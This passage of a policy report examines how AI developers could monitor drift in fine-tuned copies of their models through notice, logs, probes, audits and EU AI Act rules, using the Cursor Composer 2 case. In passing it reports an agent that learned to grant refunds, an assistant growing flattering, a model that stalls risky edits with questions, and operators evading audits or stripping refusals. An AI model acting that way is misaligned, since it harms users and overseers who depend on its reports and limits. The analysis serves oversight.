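|---|---|---|
| Notice | Say in advance that it will fine-tune the model or add a memory store | The copy's answers change without notice; the company hosting the training reports it |
| Update log | Record every change with its date | An outside check detects a change that has no entry |
| Retesting | Run agreed probes after a set number of changes and send the scores | A missing score is obvious; an invented one is not, unless hardware signs it |
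| Incident reports | Report serious failures within a few days | Users, journalists or a court reveal the failure first |
| Audit | Let an auditor inspect the copy and its records | A refusal is obvious; showing the auditor a different copy is not |
| Rollback | Return to the last accepted version if a score crosses a limit | Outside readings don't go back to their earlier values |
| Loss of access | Stop using the model when the agreement ends | A host can cut the operator off; a downloaded copy can go on running unseen |

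A breach of contract is easiest to notice when something is due on a fixed date. If a law firm must send the developer a score on the first of each month and doesn't, the developer knows on the second. Incident reports are harder to enforce, because a firm that sends none may have had no incidents or may have kept quiet about them. A contract can reduce this problem by requiring a named person to sign a monthly statement that there was nothing to report, since people are often more reluctant to sign something false than to leave a report unwritten.

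The wording also has to cover the different ways a copy can change. A duty to report "fine-tuning" would not have applied to the customer-service agent that learned to hand out refunds, since its weights never changed. A better clause would cover changes to the weights, instructions and tools, and require a new test after a set number of new memories.

### Terms already in use

Companies that host models already apply some of these duties. OpenAI tests fine-tuned models, AWS can suspend customers, and Anthropic has a 30-day retention rule. These companies control the machines, so they can apply these measures without relying on the customer's word. But the measures address harmful content and abuse, so a customer's assistant could become steadily more flattering without violating any of them.

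Open-weight licences apply even to operators that no host supervises. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, an earlier model in the family behind Cursor's Composer 2, under the MIT licence with one added clause. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. In the copy on Hugging Face, the added clause requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to "prominently display" the model's name in their user interface. The clause also covers products built on modified versions. A thread on Hacker News quotes the same clause for Kimi K2.5, with only the model's name changed.

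The licence contains none of the seven duties. An operator can remove a Kimi model's refusals, retrain it every night and sell the result without telling Moonshot or testing anything. The only added obligation is attribution, which depends on the size of the business, not the risk, so a small company selling a version that helps with fraud doesn't owe it. Moonshot provides the model "as is" and accepts no liability for what the model does.

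### How Composer 2's origin came to light

Even an attribution clause is hard to enforce if nobody knows which model a product uses. Cursor launched Composer 2 on March 19, 2026 without mentioning Kimi K2.5. According to VentureBeat, a developer who posts as Fynn worked out the connection within hours. Fynn sent the Cursor app's traffic through a proxy, a program that can record requests as they leave a computer. One request contained the model's internal name, which included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for Composer 1.5 and quickly did the same for Composer 2.

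Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, confirmed the connection. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". In a statement that Willison reproduced, Moonshot described Cursor's access through the hosting company Fireworks AI as "part of an authorized commercial partnership".

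It is unclear whether Cursor broke the attribution clause. The newsletter Natural 20 put Cursor's revenue at a reported $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, more than eight times the licence's threshold. VentureBeat suggested that Cursor may not have met the requirement at first. But Moonshot could have agreed to different terms with its commercial partners, and Robinson wrote in a post reproduced by Dataconomy that Cursor was following the licence. Moonshot made no complaint in its public statement.

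The main lesson for anyone designing a duty of notice is that the discovery depended largely on luck. Cursor could have renamed the model before launch, as Fynn pointed out, or kept the earlier block in place. The discovery also revealed only where the model came from. Even if Cursor had displayed "Kimi K2.5" from the first day, Moonshot would still have known nothing about Composer's habit of putting off risky edits by asking questions.

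Fireworks AI was in a better position to track changes to the model, because Cursor used its platform both for reinforcement learning and for running the model. A developer that licenses its model through a host could require the host to report the date of each training run and the results of an agreed test. The developer would then learn about training runs even if the customer didn't disclose them, and the host would not have to share any of the customer's data. This works only while the customer rents the host's machines, because a customer that downloads the weights can train the model elsewhere.

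### Cursor and the one-third guideline

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the organisation that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. An organisation that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider. According to Freshfields, the underlying test is whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission uses computing power as a guide. According to its *General FAQ*, a modifier becomes a provider when its training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

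Robinson's post makes it possible to apply this guideline to Composer 2. He wrote that about a quarter of the computing power spent on the final model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training. If *B* is the compute used for Kimi K2.5 and *M* is the compute Cursor added, then

*B* = (*B* + *M*) / 4, so *M* = 3*B*

The guideline sets the limit at *M* = *B*/3, and Cursor's training was about nine times that. Robinson's estimate was rough, but Cursor would fall below the limit only if the base accounted for more than three quarters of the total instead of one quarter.

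On these figures, Cursor would count as the provider of a new model in the EU. However, the guidelines are not legally binding, and the Commission assesses each case individually, so it could decide otherwise. Cursor might also argue that a model built for programming isn't general-purpose, although the guidelines normally treat a model as general-purpose if it generates language and its training took more than 10²³ operations.

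Provider status would bring less scrutiny than it may seem to. The Commission limits a modifier's documentation to the changes made and the new training data. The regulator can ask for it, and companies that build products on the model receive a version of it. These documentation rules don't require the modifier to compare the new model's refusals with the old model's, or to send anything to the original developer.

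The duties are stricter for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when total training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. Their providers have to evaluate the model, test it against attacks and report serious incidents. Robinson gave only a share of the compute, but it implies a total of four times *B*. Composer 2 would therefore exceed the threshold if Kimi K2.5 took more than 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. An operator can thus push a model over the threshold by training it further.

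Compute is a poor guide to drift, however. Training on the ten harmful examples that undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals took far less than a third of the compute that built the model. If a modifier neither knows the original compute nor can estimate it, the limit is instead a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk. Ordinary fine-tuning will rarely reach even the lower figure. The Commission intends this, because it doesn't want every company that customises a model to take on a provider's paperwork. But Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that when a change falls below the limit, neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who has to make sure that the modified model complies. In that case, possibly nobody updates the model's documentation.

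### Systems that continue to learn

The Act's separate rules for AI systems used in sensitive areas directly address continued learning. A system is "high-risk" if it serves a listed purpose, such as recruitment, education or law enforcement, or if it is a safety component in certain regulated products. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

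Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. As *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains, a change qualifies if it was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The definition covers the whole system, so a new prompt, tool or memory store can qualify, as can new weights.

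Systems that keep learning after release get an exception. Under *Article 43*, changes the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, the provider must also have assessed them in advance. Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that retrains a hiring tool on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift its performance for different groups. If the provider planned for this and set limits, the retraining can continue without a new assessment. If the tool moves outside those limits, the exception no longer applies.

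This resembles the FDA's change control plans, but the outside check is weaker. Under the AI Act, providers of most systems on the list of sensitive purposes, including hiring tools, carry out the assessment themselves, without an independent body. They also decide how much future change the assessment covers. Schnurr calls this a strategic choice, because a broadly written assessment leaves room for more updates. A provider could misuse that freedom by covering almost any change, although the authorities could still challenge the assessment.

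When a change does require a new assessment, EU product rules let the provider skip tests on anything the change doesn't affect. This makes sense for a machine with separate parts, but it is hard to know which tests to skip for a language model, because fine-tuning on everyday instructions can weaken unrelated refusals.

Gradual drift is hard to handle under these rules because there may never be a single change large enough to count. Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically check whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification, which would catch a system that loses a point a month. He also warns about the extra work for companies and would exempt routine updates. His paper is part of a project that received support or input from companies that would have to do some of that work, including Apple and Microsoft. The concern is still reasonable, because providers would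 put off fixing faults if every small correction risked a new assessment.

Drift can also spread from one system to another. Schnurr describes a hospital in which one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses those scores to set the sensitivity of its alarms on the ward. The first system's vendor recalibrates it on newer patients, as the vendor's plan allows, and the system's predictions improve. The ward system is unchanged, but it now receives scores unlike those used to validate it and may miss patients who are getting worse. The Act requires providers to study such interactions "where relevant", but the ward system's vendor first has to learn that the scores have changed, and a contract could require the hospital to report this.

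### When an operator becomes the provider

*Article 25* of the EU AI Act makes an operator responsible as the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies the system, puts its own name on it, or gives a high-risk purpose to a system that did not have one. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that particular system. For example, a company that builds a tool for ranking job applicants on top of a general chatbot becomes the provider of that tool.

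The original developer still has to help the operator that has become the new provider. Since July 2026 the article has specified that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. Schnurr finds no direct duty on the operator to tell the original developer about modifications. The developer might come across the system in the EU database where providers register high-risk systems, but only if the operator has registered it.

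A developer can also avoid the duty to help by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. But an operator that ignores the statement has good reason not to contact the developer, who then loses a chance to learn about the copy.

The article's rule on written agreements could be more useful for monitoring. The provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The required help again goes to the operator, but since the two sides need a written agreement anyway, they could add a duty for the operator to send test scores back to the supplier.

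After a high-risk system is sold, the European Commission's text of *Article 72* requires its provider to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, including data that users may supply. An operator that has become the provider takes on this duty. The party legally required to watch for drift is therefore often the one that caused it, and the developer who holds the original baseline has no right to the results.

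### When the rules apply

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. Models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Composer 2 came out in March 2026, so the later deadline doesn't apply to it.

The rules for high-risk systems were also due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for systems on the list of sensitive purposes and August 2, 2028 for those in regulated products.

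The duty to monitor AI systems after sale may apply earlier than the postponed requirements. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, but the monitoring duty is in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert lists monitoring and incident reporting as applicable since August 2, 2026 for AI in regulated products. The difference probably has little effect yet, because the requirements that the monitoring is meant to check don't apply to those products until 2028, and the Commission's template for monitoring plans isn't due until September 2027.

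Systems for sensitive purposes that are on the market before December 2027 come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them later, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Companies therefore have a reason to launch early and to describe later changes as minor. It is also unclear how to judge those changes, because the definition of a substantial modification depends on what the first assessment foresaw, and an older system may never have had one. Schnurr notes that general chatbots have the same problem because nobody has assessed them for a specific purpose.

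### Closed government networks

Article 2 of the AI Act, reproduced by ETO AGORA, excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A developer that supplies such a system to an army therefore has to rely on its contract for monitoring. Police forces have no such exclusion, but the Act's monitoring duty doesn't cover their sensitive operational data.

In Anthropic's arrangement with the US Department of War, the company has a usage policy but no technical access to the deployed model. The department's approval tests cover the model as delivered, but they can't detect drift from a memory store or instructions added later.

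If the department broke the usage policy, Anthropic could learn of it only from the department, a cloud supplier or the press. Anthropic could then refuse to supply the next model, but it couldn't take back the one already running.

The department has a good argument for keeping things this way. It already feared that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, and a contractual right to force a rollback would create that power, even if the developer meant to use it only for safety. A more acceptable clause would leave every decision with the department. Its own cleared staff would run the developer's probes after each change and send back the scores once security officers had checked them. The developer would learn whether its model was drifting, but it would have to trust the scores, since it couldn't send its own auditor without the department's permission.

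### Audit rights and the case against them

Operators outside government also have good reasons to refuse an audit. A law firm that has promised its clients confidentiality can't break that promise to let a software supplier inspect the training data. Data protection law limits what a hospital can show. A company that writes incident reports may also be creating evidence for a future lawsuit.

Trade secrets matter most when the developer and the operator compete. By Robinson's figures, three quarters of the compute in Composer 2 was Cursor's own, and Cursor's training data and reward function are a large part of what makes the product different. An auditor from Moonshot who inspected them would learn how to build a rival product. Article 25 of the AI Act protects trade secrets and confidential business information even where it requires companies to cooperate.

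Operators can also object that the bargain is one-sided, because a developer that disclaims all responsibility for its model is in a weak position to demand monthly reports from the people who use it. Audits take time too, which is a burden for a company that releases a new version every few hours.

These objections are strong against a general right to inspect everything, but much weaker against a right to a few test scores. An agreement could therefore let the auditor see more only when the results call for it:

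1. The operator sends a score for each kind of behavior every month.
2. If a score crosses the agreed limit, an independent auditor tests the copy on the operator's premises.
3. If those tests don't explain the change, the auditor reads the update log and then the relevant training data or memories.
4. The auditor tells the developer what caused the drift and whether the operator has fixed it, without passing on any of the text.

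Both sides would choose the auditor, and the contract would let the developer use the findings only for safety. A law firm might not accept even the third step if the memories contain privileged advice. It could instead agree to roll its copy back to the last accepted version whenever the cause remains unknown, which would protect its clients' secrets but lose some of what the copy had learned.

A regulator could carry out the inspections instead, which would keep trade secrets away from competitors. The July amendments clarified the powers of the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising AI, to inspect remotely and on site. But according to Orrick, the Office's exclusive authority mainly covers systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. When one company adapts another's model, national authorities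 usually supervise the resulting system, so the regulator that examines the adapted copy may not be the one that knows the original.

These duties don't help if operators can choose a model without them. A company deciding between two similar open models, one that requires monthly reports and audits and one with only Moonshot's single clause, has an obvious reason to take the second. Developers would find it easier to ask for test scores if their competitors asked too. Article 25 lets the AI Office recommend standard contract terms for the makers of high-risk systems and their suppliers. These terms could include a duty to report drift to the original developer, but they would be voluntary and would not cover most chatbots and coding assistants.
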